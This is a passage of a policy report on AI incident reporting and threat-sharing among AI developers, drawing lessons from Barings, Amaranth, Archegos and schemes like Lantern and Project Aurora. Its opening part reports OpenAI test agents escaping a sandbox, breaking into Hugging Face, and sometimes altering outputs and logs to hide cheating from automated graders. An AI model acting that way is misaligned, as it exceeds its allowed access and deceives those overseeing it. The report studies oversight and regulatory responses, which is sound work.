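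On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, that the damage was not catastrophic and that the law excludes safety evaluations.

The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than that account suggests. It applies only to the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. The agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating by altering their outputs and message logs. OpenAI says these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors saw and were nearly all aimed at automated graders, not people. California would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The office's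 conclusion is defensible, but the evaluation exclusion alone does not justify it.

Even if the law had applied, it would have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI recognised its models' role on 20 July, and its deadline to report would have been 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. A legal duty to report matters more when a company would otherwise not disclose an incident. KQED's article points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often developers have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

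The EU code covers the incident more clearly, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did much of the hacking. It is unclear how far the reporting duty extends to such a model.

#### The response in the states

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had informed law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had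 led to the hack.

OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

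Regulators have also had to rely on what OpenAI chose to show outsiders. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour at the company's invitation. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem or whether its safeguards worked. A regulator with the power to demand records could have asked why the alert of 27 June did not stop the test.

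### Federal coordination

In July 2026, the White House announced a coordination group that deals mainly with software vulnerabilities and is also meant to stop its members from duplicating one another's work. Trump had ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House did not name them. The Frontier Model Forum mostly leaves such developers out.

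On 4 October, Trump announced a broader task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), it is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. Jay Clayton, who led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, chairs the task force. At its first meeting, it created three subcommittees, one to work with infrastructure operators, one on incident reporting and response, and one on law enforcement.

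The task force met again on 12 November. Members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They announced no rule or new legal protection, and the 2015 law that protects some of this sharing is due to expire on 11 December.

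The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The concern is reasonable, because working with those operators is one of CISA's main jobs. A 2022 law directs the agency to require them to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. If the task force builds a separate reporting channel, a hospital under attack might have to work out which office to call, or call both.

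### The proposal for a threat fusion centre

Supporters of an AI threat fusion centre want the government and AI companies to share intelligence routinely instead of improvising during a crisis. Their main example is from 12 June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability, while Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards.

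Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work across all uses. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman, who proposes the centre, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts or standard process.

She expects biology to be harder. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to share information about them. Biological attacks are rare, much of the intelligence about them is classified, and a developer may not know which questions a hostile government's scientists would ask its model. A centre could tell the developer what to look for, and the developer could report what it found.

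Other organisations have proposed similar arrangements. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the federal government to designate a single point for combining information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national-security intelligence with developers. OpenAI's plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), calls for a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share threat information and deploy urgent fixes, according to TechInformed. Such a hub would suit cases like Storm-2139, in which Microsoft saw only the misuse on its own platform.

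The June suspension is good evidence that the government needs a clear procedure, but weaker evidence that it needs a new intelligence centre. According to Anthropic, the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. A centre could have given both sides' experts the same test results sooner, but it would not have decided how much risk was acceptable or who had the authority to take a model offline.

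The episode might also make companies more reluctant to join a fusion centre. If a jailbreak can take a developer's best models offline for 18 days, the developer has a reason not to share information about the next jailbreak. The centre would therefore need rules on whether officials could restrict companies' models based on information those companies had shared with it.

### Do mandatory reports discourage voluntary sharing?

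The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies may keep quiet about near-misses if lawmakers define incidents too broadly. It also warns that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, and that large numbers of minor reports can hide the serious ones. If a deadline is too short, a company may have to explain an incident before it understands the cause. A government may also mistake the power to receive reports for the ability to act on them.

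FinCEN's millions of reports support the concern about volume. The Hugging Face incident supports the concern about haste, because on 19 July OpenAI had an alert but did not know that it involved another company. However, a law can require a brief first notice and a full explanation later. SB 53 requires only a short statement and allows developers to amend it.

Mandatory and voluntary reporting can also exist side by side, as they do in US aviation. Aircraft operators must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately. Since 1976, pilots and others have also been able to report near-misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

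This arrangement supports the Forum's view that near-misses need a protected channel, but it does not support the idea that a reporting duty must weaken such a channel. Pilots have a reason to use the voluntary system because regulators could otherwise penalise them. An AI developer that risks no penalty for hiding a near-miss gains less from a promise of leniency.

The AI laws are too new, and California's is too narrow, to test the Forum's prediction. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and four months later the Forum was reporting good results from its own sharing. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, so it was unlikely to discourage companies from discussing near-misses. A duty to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would be a better test. It would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without requiring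 companies to report every failed escape from a sandbox.

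## Failures of cross-market surveillance and their AI counterparts

Exchanges and regulators have had reporting duties and sharing agreements for decades, yet some traders have built up positions whose full size nobody else knew. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after losing £927 million. The hedge fund Amaranth lost more than $2 billion in 2006, and banks that dealt with the investment firm Archegos lost more than $10 billion in 2021. AI companies could repeat some of the mistakes behind these losses, and would also have problems that the exchanges and banks did not.

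### Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a merchant bank. He traded futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, which were listed on both the Singapore exchange (SIMEX) and the Osaka exchange. He was making large one-sided bets, mostly that Japanese shares would not fall. His managers believed that he was buying on whichever exchange was cheaper and selling the same amount on the other, which carries little risk because a gain on one exchange offsets a loss on the other.

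Leeson hid his losses in an account numbered 88888, which his staff left out of their reports to London. He could do this because he supervised both the trading and the office that recorded it. The hidden losses had reached £208 million by the end of 1994. As share prices fell after the Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995, he bought more futures. By 23 February he held more than 61,000 Nikkei contracts, including 49 per cent of all outstanding March contracts. He left Singapore that evening. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings had recorded capital of only about £350 million.

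SIMEX officials had noticed the size of the positions and asked Barings about them. The bank believed that matching positions in Osaka offset the risk, and it assured SIMEX that it could meet its obligations. SIMEX could have checked this, because the Osaka exchange regularly published the positions of its most active traders, but it apparently never did. According to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*, the Singapore government concluded that SIMEX was not responsible for managing its members' affairs but could have identified signs of irregularities.

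Checking the Osaka list would not have fixed the bank's internal controls, which the official British inquiry considered the main cause of the collapse. SIMEX's own data were also unreliable, because Leeson had his staff enter fictitious trades that made his positions look smaller at the end of the day. But even a late check could have helped. According to the Singapore report cited in Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling*, stopping Leeson at the end of January would have kept the loss to about a quarter of its final size, and Barings could probably have survived.

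#### The declarations of 1996

Regulators from 16 countries met at Windsor, England, in May 1995 and agreed that a single regulator or exchange might not know all of a firm's large exposures, according to IOSCO's *A Resolution Concerning Cross-Border Transactions* (1995). In March 1996, regulators from 14 jurisdictions signed a declaration on sharing information at Boca Raton, Florida. On the same day, 49 exchanges and clearing houses (the organisations that guarantee trades) from 18 countries signed a companion agreement. These were the first multilateral agreements of their kind for derivatives, according to *International Regulatory Responses to Derivatives Crises* (2001) by Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, from 1996 to 1999.

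The Boca declaration lists events that entitle a regulator to ask another for information. One is a single exchange member holding at least 25 per cent of the long or short positions in a contract with more than 100,000 outstanding. Others include a large fall in a member's capital and unusually large payments to cover losses. Leeson's Nikkei position would probably have passed the 25 per cent threshold.

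The declaration is not legally binding, and a regulator can refuse a request if it has a good-faith reason or thinks answering would harm the public interest. The text of the exchanges' own agreement is not public, according to the CFTC's *Boca Declaration Signatories*. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among AI developers is not public either.

Within three months of the signing, the Japanese trading company Sumitomo announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on copper, a figure it later raised to $2.6 billion. The CFTC concluded that Sumitomo had manipulated the price. Its staff had suspected manipulation since 1995, but the original declaration dealt mainly with firms in financial trouble, and Sumitomo was rich enough to absorb the loss. In March 1998 the signatories amended the declaration to cover manipulation and other abuse (CFTC, *International Futures Regulators Amend Declaration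 on Cooperation and Supervision*, 1998). Regulators can now also request information when prices move unusually or when they suspect that a customer is building a position large enough to affect the price.

An AI agreement written in response to distillation could be too narrow in the same way. Its members would do better to list the events they already know about and let a company ask about other events if it explains its reason for asking.

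#### Data that AI companies hold but do not compare

AI companies already have records that would be more useful if combined. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations the day they compared evidence, but that was a week after the break-in had ended. The Forum's members could agree on triggers like those in the Boca declaration. For instance, a provider that closed 100 linked accounts might have to ask the others whether they recognised the payment details. Staff would then not have to judge whether each case was suspicious enough to justify a request.

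A closer parallel to Barings would be a customer who makes a reassuring claim that only another company can verify. Someone who asks Claude for code to break into a network might say that OpenAI has already vetted them as a security researcher. With the customer's permission, Anthropic could ask OpenAI to confirm this with a yes or no. This would avoid most of the privacy problems of sharing prompts, and neither company would have to search other customers' records.

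Most comparisons of records between AI providers would be harder than the one SIMEX failed to make. SIMEX officials knew the name of the firm, the other exchange and the type of contract to look for. An AI provider that sees a suspicious prompt usually doesn't know who the user is, which other providers they may have used or what kind of prompt to look for there.

### Amaranth

Amaranth, an $8 billion hedge fund, dominated trading in US natural gas in 2006. It traded on two exchanges, the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). The CFTC fully regulated NYMEX, but a law passed in 2000 exempted electronic energy exchanges such as ICE from most oversight.

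NYMEX examined any trader that held more than 12,000 gas contracts for a single month. Amaranth at times held as many as 100,000, equal to about 5 per cent of the gas the United States used in a year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007).

In August 2006, NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its positions in contracts for September and October. The fund did so, but used swaps on ICE to keep its overall position the same, and within days it was increasing that position again. By the end of the month it had bet on a fall in price with nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE. At that size, a one-cent change in the gas price gained or lost the fund $10 million. When Amaranth's lead trader predicted that the CFTC would ask about a jump in the price, another trader replied, "Until they monitor swaps no big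 deal."

The fund then lost more than $2 billion on its gas positions between late August and mid-September and had to sell its whole portfolio.

NYMEX had no routine access to traders' positions on ICE, so it could not know that its order had failed. A daily list of those positions would have revealed the failure, but neither NYMEX nor the CFTC had the authority to limit trading on ICE.

#### The change in US law

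The 2008 farm bill partly closed the gap. If a contract on an exempt exchange played a significant part in setting prices, the exchange had to monitor trading in it, control the size of positions and report large traders to the CFTC. In July 2009 the CFTC applied this rule to ICE's main natural gas contract. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, abolished the exempt category.

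Limits on total positions took much longer. A court struck down the CFTC's first attempt in 2012, and the agency did not adopt a replacement until October 2020. For natural gas, the federal limits apply only shortly before a contract expires, and the exchanges oversee positions in later months. The Senate subcommittee had asked for closer oversight of every month, because Amaranth had also distorted the prices of contracts many months from expiry.

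#### Displacement from one AI model to another

A ban by an AI provider can fail in the same way as NYMEX's order. Even if the Forum's members share every warning, they have no more power over outsiders such as xAI and the Chinese developers than NYMEX had over ICE.

A user who switches models usually loses more than Amaranth did by switching exchanges. Gas prices on NYMEX and ICE were virtually identical until the last half hour of a contract's life, so the fund gave up almost nothing. Someone banned from the most capable model may be unable to finish a difficult cyberattack with a weaker one, so a ban can reduce harm even if the user goes elsewhere. This is less true of easy tasks, such as writing the fake political posts in Kenya, which almost any current model could have done.

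Open-weight models are harder to oversee than ICE was. The exchange kept records, and Senate investigators later reconstructed Amaranth's trading from millions of transactions. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no record to obtain. Congress could also bring ICE under the same rules as its rival because ICE was a company that wanted to stay in business, whereas nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

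Stricter rules can push more activity out of sight. Norm Coleman, the subcommittee's senior Republican, supported regulating electronic exchanges but warned that "we cannot drive traders to the far less transparent and unregulated markets", according to the press release *Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coleman Report On Excessive Speculation*. AI providers face a similar choice over how much identification to demand. If providers require a passport for ordinary requests, some people with bad intentions will move to open-weight models, and so will many who value their privacy.

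NYMEX's order also left it knowing less about Amaranth, because trading moved from its own market to one it could not monitor. An AI provider likewise can no longer monitor a user after closing their account. In less urgent cases, it could warn other providers before closing the account, or restrict the account's riskiest functions and keep monitoring it. It could not justify waiting if the user seemed close to hurting someone.

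### Archegos

Archegos was the investor Bill Hwang's family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It made most of its bets through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The client can therefore profit from a share without owning it, and the bank usually buys the shares to protect itself.

US prosecutors said Archegos's positions grew from about $10 billion in March 2020 to $160 billion a year later. The firm spread them over several banks, but many were bets on the same few companies, including the media group ViacomCBS. On 22 March 2021, ViacomCBS announced it would sell new shares, and its share price fell sharply. Three days later, Archegos told its banks that it had about $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left.

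Each bank knew the size of its own swaps with Archegos but not the total across all the banks. This mattered because they would all need to sell the same shares if Archegos failed. A bank with $20 billion of shares might expect to sell them over several weeks without moving the price much, but that estimate would be wrong if five other banks had to sell just as many at the same time. When Archegos failed, Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura about $2.9 billion.

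The banks could not have relied on Archegos to report its total positions truthfully. In July 2024, a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, after hearing evidence that his firm had misled banks about its positions elsewhere. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

#### What the reporting rules captured

US regulators did not know the total either. Several rules required large investors to report their positions, but each rule either did not cover Archegos or required it to report little.

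| US rule in March 2021 | What it covered | Why it missed the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Form 13F | Large investment managers' holdings of US-listed shares, every quarter | Swaps did not count as holdings |
| Schedules 13D and 13G | Anyone with more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares | Swaps settled in cash normally carry no votes |
| Form PF | Confidential reports on hedge funds and other private funds | Family offices did not have to file it |
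| Swap reporting to data repositories | Swaps on individual shares | Reporting did not begin until November 2021 |

The shares appeared in public filings, but under the names of the banks that had bought them. An outsider could have seen that several banks owned a lot of ViacomCBS stock, but not that they held it because of the same client.

Congress had ordered the reporting of these swaps in 2010, but the rule that might have revealed Archegos took effect 11 years later, eight months after the firm collapsed. Regulators can now use the reports to add up a firm's swaps with different dealers. In December 2021 the SEC proposed making very large swap positions public, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

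#### AI customers whose total use nobody can see

A company can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft at the same time, and also use OpenAI's models. AWS does not show Anthropic the prompts sent through AWS, and OpenAI has no right to see any prompts sent to Claude. If the company is a reseller, even its own records may not identify the people who wrote the prompts. The customer may be the only party entitled to see its total use, just as Hwang's firm was the only party entitled to see its total positions.

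The Forum's agreement would not solve this, because its members share only what they consider a threat. Before March 2021, a bank might have seen Archegos as a valuable client with no record of missed payments, and so had no reason to warn anyone. The remedy for swaps was to report all of them, suspicious or not, where a regulator could see them.

In an equivalent for AI, providers and cloud hosts could report only how much each large business customer used, without the prompts, and a regulator could add up the figures. This would protect privacy better than sharing text, but it would be much less informative than the swap reports, because high usage alone doesn't indicate danger. Hwang's position of $120 billion, backed by less than $10 billion, would have been dangerous even if he had been honest, while a software company that sends 100 million prompts a month may be harmless.

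### Positions can be added up and prompts cannot

Surveillance across markets depends heavily on adding up positions. If a trader has bought 60,000 contracts on one exchange and sold 60,000 of the same kind on another, the positions cancel out. If the trader has bought 60,000 on both, the risk is twice that of either position alone. An official who knows the totals can recognise the danger without knowing why the trader took the positions.

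Ten prompts cannot be added up in this way. Together they might form a plan for an attack, a chapter of a novel or ten unrelated pieces of homework. Someone has to read them to find out, whereas SIMEX needed only a number from Osaka. One correct answer about making a virus more contagious could also matter more than a million routine requests, so a user may have made few requests when the danger is greatest.

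A few measures of AI use can be added up across providers. The number of questions a customer asks a model is a rough guide to how much a distiller could learn from it, and the computing power a customer rents is a guide to how large a model it could train. Surveillance modelled on markets is therefore best suited to detecting distillation and large training runs. It is least suited to detecting requests for help with weapons, because providers would need to compare what the user asked.

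Trading losses can also reveal what exchanges and regulators miss. Traders in futures and swaps must make payments as their losses mount, and these payments eventually exposed Leeson, Amaranth and Archegos. AI providers get no equivalent signal when someone uses a model to plan a crime, so if they don't compare records, they may never learn of misuse they missed.

### Business gained by not asking

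SIMEX might have discovered Leeson's positions if it had been more willing to question a valuable customer. According to Brown and Steenbeek, Barings was the second-largest trader on the exchange in December 1994 and the largest by the end of February, with almost 9 per cent of all trading. SIMEX was competing with Osaka for the same business and relaxed its position limits for the bank. ICE likewise gained the trading that NYMEX had tried to stop.

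Credit Suisse earned only about $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020 and eventually lost more than 300 times that amount on the firm. But a bank that demanded to see Archegos's whole portfolio risked losing the client to a bank that did not. Caution would have cost the bank revenue immediately, and nobody could be sure that it would ever prevent a loss.

AI providers have even less reason than Credit Suisse did to question their customers. Credit Suisse bore the loss from its own mistake, but if an AI provider fails to notice that a customer is defrauding people on a dating app, the victims bear most of the loss and the provider still collects its fees. Many honest customers also dislike being watched, so a company can advertise that it keeps fewer records. AWS introduced a requirement to share prompts with developers and dropped it within months.

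Distillation is an exception because the developer itself is the victim. It loses business to the copy, so it has a reason to investigate even customers who pay on time. This may explain why distillation is the clearest reported case of the Forum's members sharing information about particular adversaries. Their cooperation against distillers is therefore weak evidence that they would work as hard to protect other people from fraud.

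A common minimum standard would reduce the advantage that providers gain by not asking customers who they are. If every provider had to identify customers who wanted the riskiest functions, those customers could not avoid identification by switching providers. Competitors would take a legal risk by agreeing on such a standard, so a regulator would be better placed to set it. The standard could be short. Kuprianov (1995) concluded in *Derivatives Debacles* that Barings and similar cases called for more international cooperation among regulators but not for sweeping reform.

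### Members that receive more than they contribute

Even companies that want to detect misuse may prefer to let others do the work. Suppose six developers can send each other warnings. Each warning costs the sender $5,000, mostly for staff to check the evidence and remove innocent customers' details, and saves each of the other five companies $2,000 on its own investigations. The total saving is $10,000, twice the cost, but the sender gets none of it.

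| Members that send warnings | Monthly result for each sender | Monthly result for each non-sender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $5,000 gain | – |
| 5 | $3,000 gain | $10,000 gain |
| 4 | $1,000 gain | $8,000 gain |
| 3 | $1,000 loss | $6,000 gain |

If all six share information, every member is better off. But any one of them can double its gain if it stops sharing, and once three have stopped, the others lose money if they continue. The figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputations and about preventing harm. Still, the example shows how a scheme that benefits everyone can collapse without anyone breaking a rule, since the Forum has announced no duty to contribute.

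The usual remedy is to exclude members that never contribute. This works for a club whose benefits matter only to its members, but excluding an AI developer could harm everyone else, because users whom the other developers had banned would find it easier to use its service. The other members might reasonably keep sending that developer urgent warnings but withhold less important benefits, such as shared test data.

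A member can contribute less than others without taking advantage of them. In the 1996 fiscal year, the CFTC made 190 requests to foreign regulators and received 65 from them, according to Born. The agency may have been investigating more cross-border cases. Similarly, a small AI developer will find less misuse than OpenAI because it has fewer users, and a quota for warnings would tempt it to send worthless ones. A fairer test would be whether it answers questions promptly and searches its records when another member asks.

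The Boca declaration requires a regulator that receives information to try to tell the supplier what it concluded and whether it took action against the firm. A similar rule would give AI companies more reason to warn each other. For example, OpenAI could warn Anthropic about one account and learn about 20 others that the same person controlled.

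## Measured results of sharing schemes in other industries

Unlike the Boca declaration, most sharing schemes require little feedback from recipients, so their published figures mainly count what members send. These counts measure activity, but warnings have an effect only if recipients find harm they would otherwise have missed, or find it sooner.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free, voluntary service that companies and government agencies use to exchange cyber threat indicators. Participants' software sends and collects the indicators automatically. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

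| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The apparent recovery in 2024 came almost entirely from one cybersecurity company that joined in March. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million indicators. The total also adds together the service's three collections, and the company put more than 4 million indicators into each of two, so the total probably counts most of its indicators twice.

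The collapse in 2022 had a similar cause. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The volume therefore depended heavily on the decisions of one or two participants.

The inspector general partly blamed the loss of participants on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. Poor-quality information may also have driven some away. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found "limited progress" on quality even while the latest figures still showed participation and volume rising. Participants later told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the service, that the volume was less of a problem than picking out the indicators relevant to their industry. CISA now scores each indicator to help them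 choose. It acknowledged in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that speed had been the early priority and that users now want more context and precision.

None of these figures counts attacks that the service helped to stop. For the 2025 review, inspectors asked 135 participants for their views, but only 10 replied, all private organisations. The participants they interviewed found the service useful, but those who had stopped paying attention to it were probably the least likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That could be good value if it prevented a few serious attacks, but the published data are not enough to tell whether it did.

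*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the 2015 law's liability protections through 2035. Their request is stronger evidence that companies value the legal protection than that they value the government's service, because the law also covers information that companies send directly to one another.

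#### Overlap and delay in threat feeds

Companies can also buy lists of indicators, known as threat feeds, from security firms. In 2020, researchers led by Xander Bouwman of Delft University of Technology compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5 to 4 per cent. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it an average of a month after the other.

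Each vendor may have seen a different part of the attackers' activity, which would make combining the feeds valuable. But many entries could also have been wrong or useless, and the overlap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The delay is easier to interpret. Anthropic saw Alibaba move its traffic to new accounts soon after a ban, so a month-old list of account details would do little against such a campaign. But a month-old jailbreak could still be worth sharing if other developers had not yet fixed the weakness.

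### Lantern

People who sexually exploit children often use several online services. An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern to help companies connect such activity across services. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, including Meta, Discord, Microsoft and three financial institutions.

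When a Lantern member finds a violation, it can upload signals such as a username, an email address, a web link or the hash of an abusive image. Other members use the signals to look for violations on their own services. The table compares the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025) with its *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
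| Account details among them | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Images, videos and other content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web links removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 |

Members shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 but acted against 69 per cent fewer accounts, even though more companies reported their results. One possible reason is that they shared 87 per cent fewer account details, which point to a person more directly than image hashes do. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse that decline. It also warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies record results, and that the totals are minimums because reporting is voluntary.

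#### Evidence that Lantern finds additional abuse

Lantern's results come closer to measuring the effect of sharing than the government's indicator counts do, because they exclude action by the company that sent the signal. The Tech Coalition slightly overstates the results when it describes them as additional outcomes that sharing made possible, since a recipient might have found some of the same accounts itself later. In one case, Meta's signals led Roblox and Discord to new accounts but also matched some that the two companies had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to start recording such matches, which would help separate new discoveries from confirmation of old ones.

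The most persuasive figure comes from a small 2024 trial between two platforms. One noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts and telling people to contact them elsewhere under particular usernames. It sent those usernames to the other platform, which investigated them and took action on 73.5 per cent. Most of the leads were therefore good, and the second platform had apparently not yet dealt with those users. The Tech Coalition did not publish the number of usernames, so the scale of the benefit is unclear.

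Individual cases also show how one company's information can help another interpret its own. Block, a payments company, used signals from Meta to find 18 Cash App accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. The payments would have been hard to recognise without that context. Meta used signals from Twitch to find a children's football coach in Britain, whom police later arrested. The Tech Coalition naturally chose successful cases to publish, but in each one the recipient learned something specific that it had evidently missed.

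Only 15 of the 31 members shared signals in 2025, up from 8 the year before. The imbalance resembles the earlier example of AI developers that receive warnings without sending any. The Tech Coalition names the members that contribute regularly, and its latest report also names those that do not. The number of members meeting its engagement standard rose from 12 to 23 in a year. Publicity may have helped, but the Tech Coalition also gave companies more support and added new members.

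#### Lantern's safeguards

Before joining Lantern, a company must show that it has staff to investigate signals by hand. Members review each case before uploading a signal. Lantern does not close accounts automatically, and recipients must find a violation of their own rules before they act. Members also complete annual training and a compliance review, and one company had to leave after failing to meet the requirements for 2024.

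The Tech Coalition limits sharing further in more sensitive cases. During a trial with payment companies, it gave those companies a separate database, and technology companies sent them a case only after confirming that it involved money. If the suspected offender is a minor, members are expected to verify the case with extra care, and the Tech Coalition works with them to send the signal only to the company directly concerned.

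Governments cannot join Lantern or add to its database. Members must disclose within 14 days any government request or attempt to gain access, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's human-rights risks. Three companies told the Tech Coalition that they had received requests for Lantern information in 2024.

Members can delete only signals they uploaded. They deleted 44,210 in 2025, either because the storage period had ended or the signals no longer met the rules. The 2025 report does not list how many of these were mistakes or how many users successfully appealed against a ban, so nobody outside the programme can tell how often it harms innocent people.

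### Voluntary sharing between banks

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions ask one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Both institutions must register with FinCEN. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) reports that FinCEN updated its guidance in June 2026 to make clear that the provision covers fraud.

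FinCEN counts the institutions that mention this kind of sharing in their suspicious activity reports. The number rose from 398 in 2012 to 997 in 2016, and FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* gives 1,523 for 2020. These counts are good evidence that more institutions use the provision, but they do not show how many of the reports helped the police or how many the institutions would have filed anyway.

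The number of reports can be a poor measure of success, because useful sharing sometimes lowers it. Suppose a bank sees a customer receive several large payments from abroad, and another bank explains that they came from the sale of a house. The first bank then has no reason to report the customer. FinCEN lists this among the benefits of sharing. AI companies could benefit in the same way if one provider's records cleared a user whom another had flagged.

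There is a little evidence that sharing helps investigations. Law enforcement agencies' nominations for FinCEN's 2020 awards included 13 suspicious activity reports that cited section 314(b). According to FinCEN, the bank said in all 13 that information from another institution had helped its investigation. Agencies nominate their best cases, so these reports show that sharing can contribute to a successful prosecution, but not how often it does.

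Singapore has a more structured system called COSMIC, which its central bank launched in April 2024 with six large commercial banks. The banks use it to share information about business customers that may be using shell companies, misusing trade finance or helping to pay for weapons of mass destruction. A bank can request information, volunteer it or place a customer on a shared watchlist, and each step requires stronger warning signs than the one before. A bank should make its own assessment of a customer before ending the relationship. AI providers could copy these graduated thresholds, but the thresholds are not evidence that COSMIC finds more crime.

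### Project Aurora

Real sharing schemes rarely show what members would have found alone. Researchers can find this out in an experiment by running the same search on separate and combined records. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, did this for money laundering in its Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*.

The researchers created two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, made through 29 financial institutions, and hid money-laundering networks in the data. Some networks passed money through layers of accounts, while others split it into amounts too small to trigger a report. The researchers compared fixed rules, such as payment thresholds, with machine-learning models trained on labelled examples.

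| Data available | Method | Launderers detected | False alarms compared with fixed rules at separate institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution | Fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| One institution | Machine learning | Over 50% | About 40% fewer |
| All countries combined | Machine learning | About 80% | More than 75% fewer |
| All countries combined, with privacy protection | Machine learning | About 75% | About 80% fewer |

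The BIS says combined analysis found up to three times as many launderers. This figure compares the first row with the last, so it includes the benefits of both sharing data and using a better method. Machine learning more than doubled detection before anyone shared data. Combining the data then raised detection from over 50 per cent to about 80 per cent, a relative improvement of at most 60 per cent.

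The effect on false alarms was larger. For every 100 that the fixed rules produced, machine learning at separate institutions produced about 60, and machine learning on the combined, protected data produced about 20. In another test, a model that institutions trained together without exchanging transaction records also produced about 60, which suggests that the drop from 60 to 20 came from seeing payments at other institutions.

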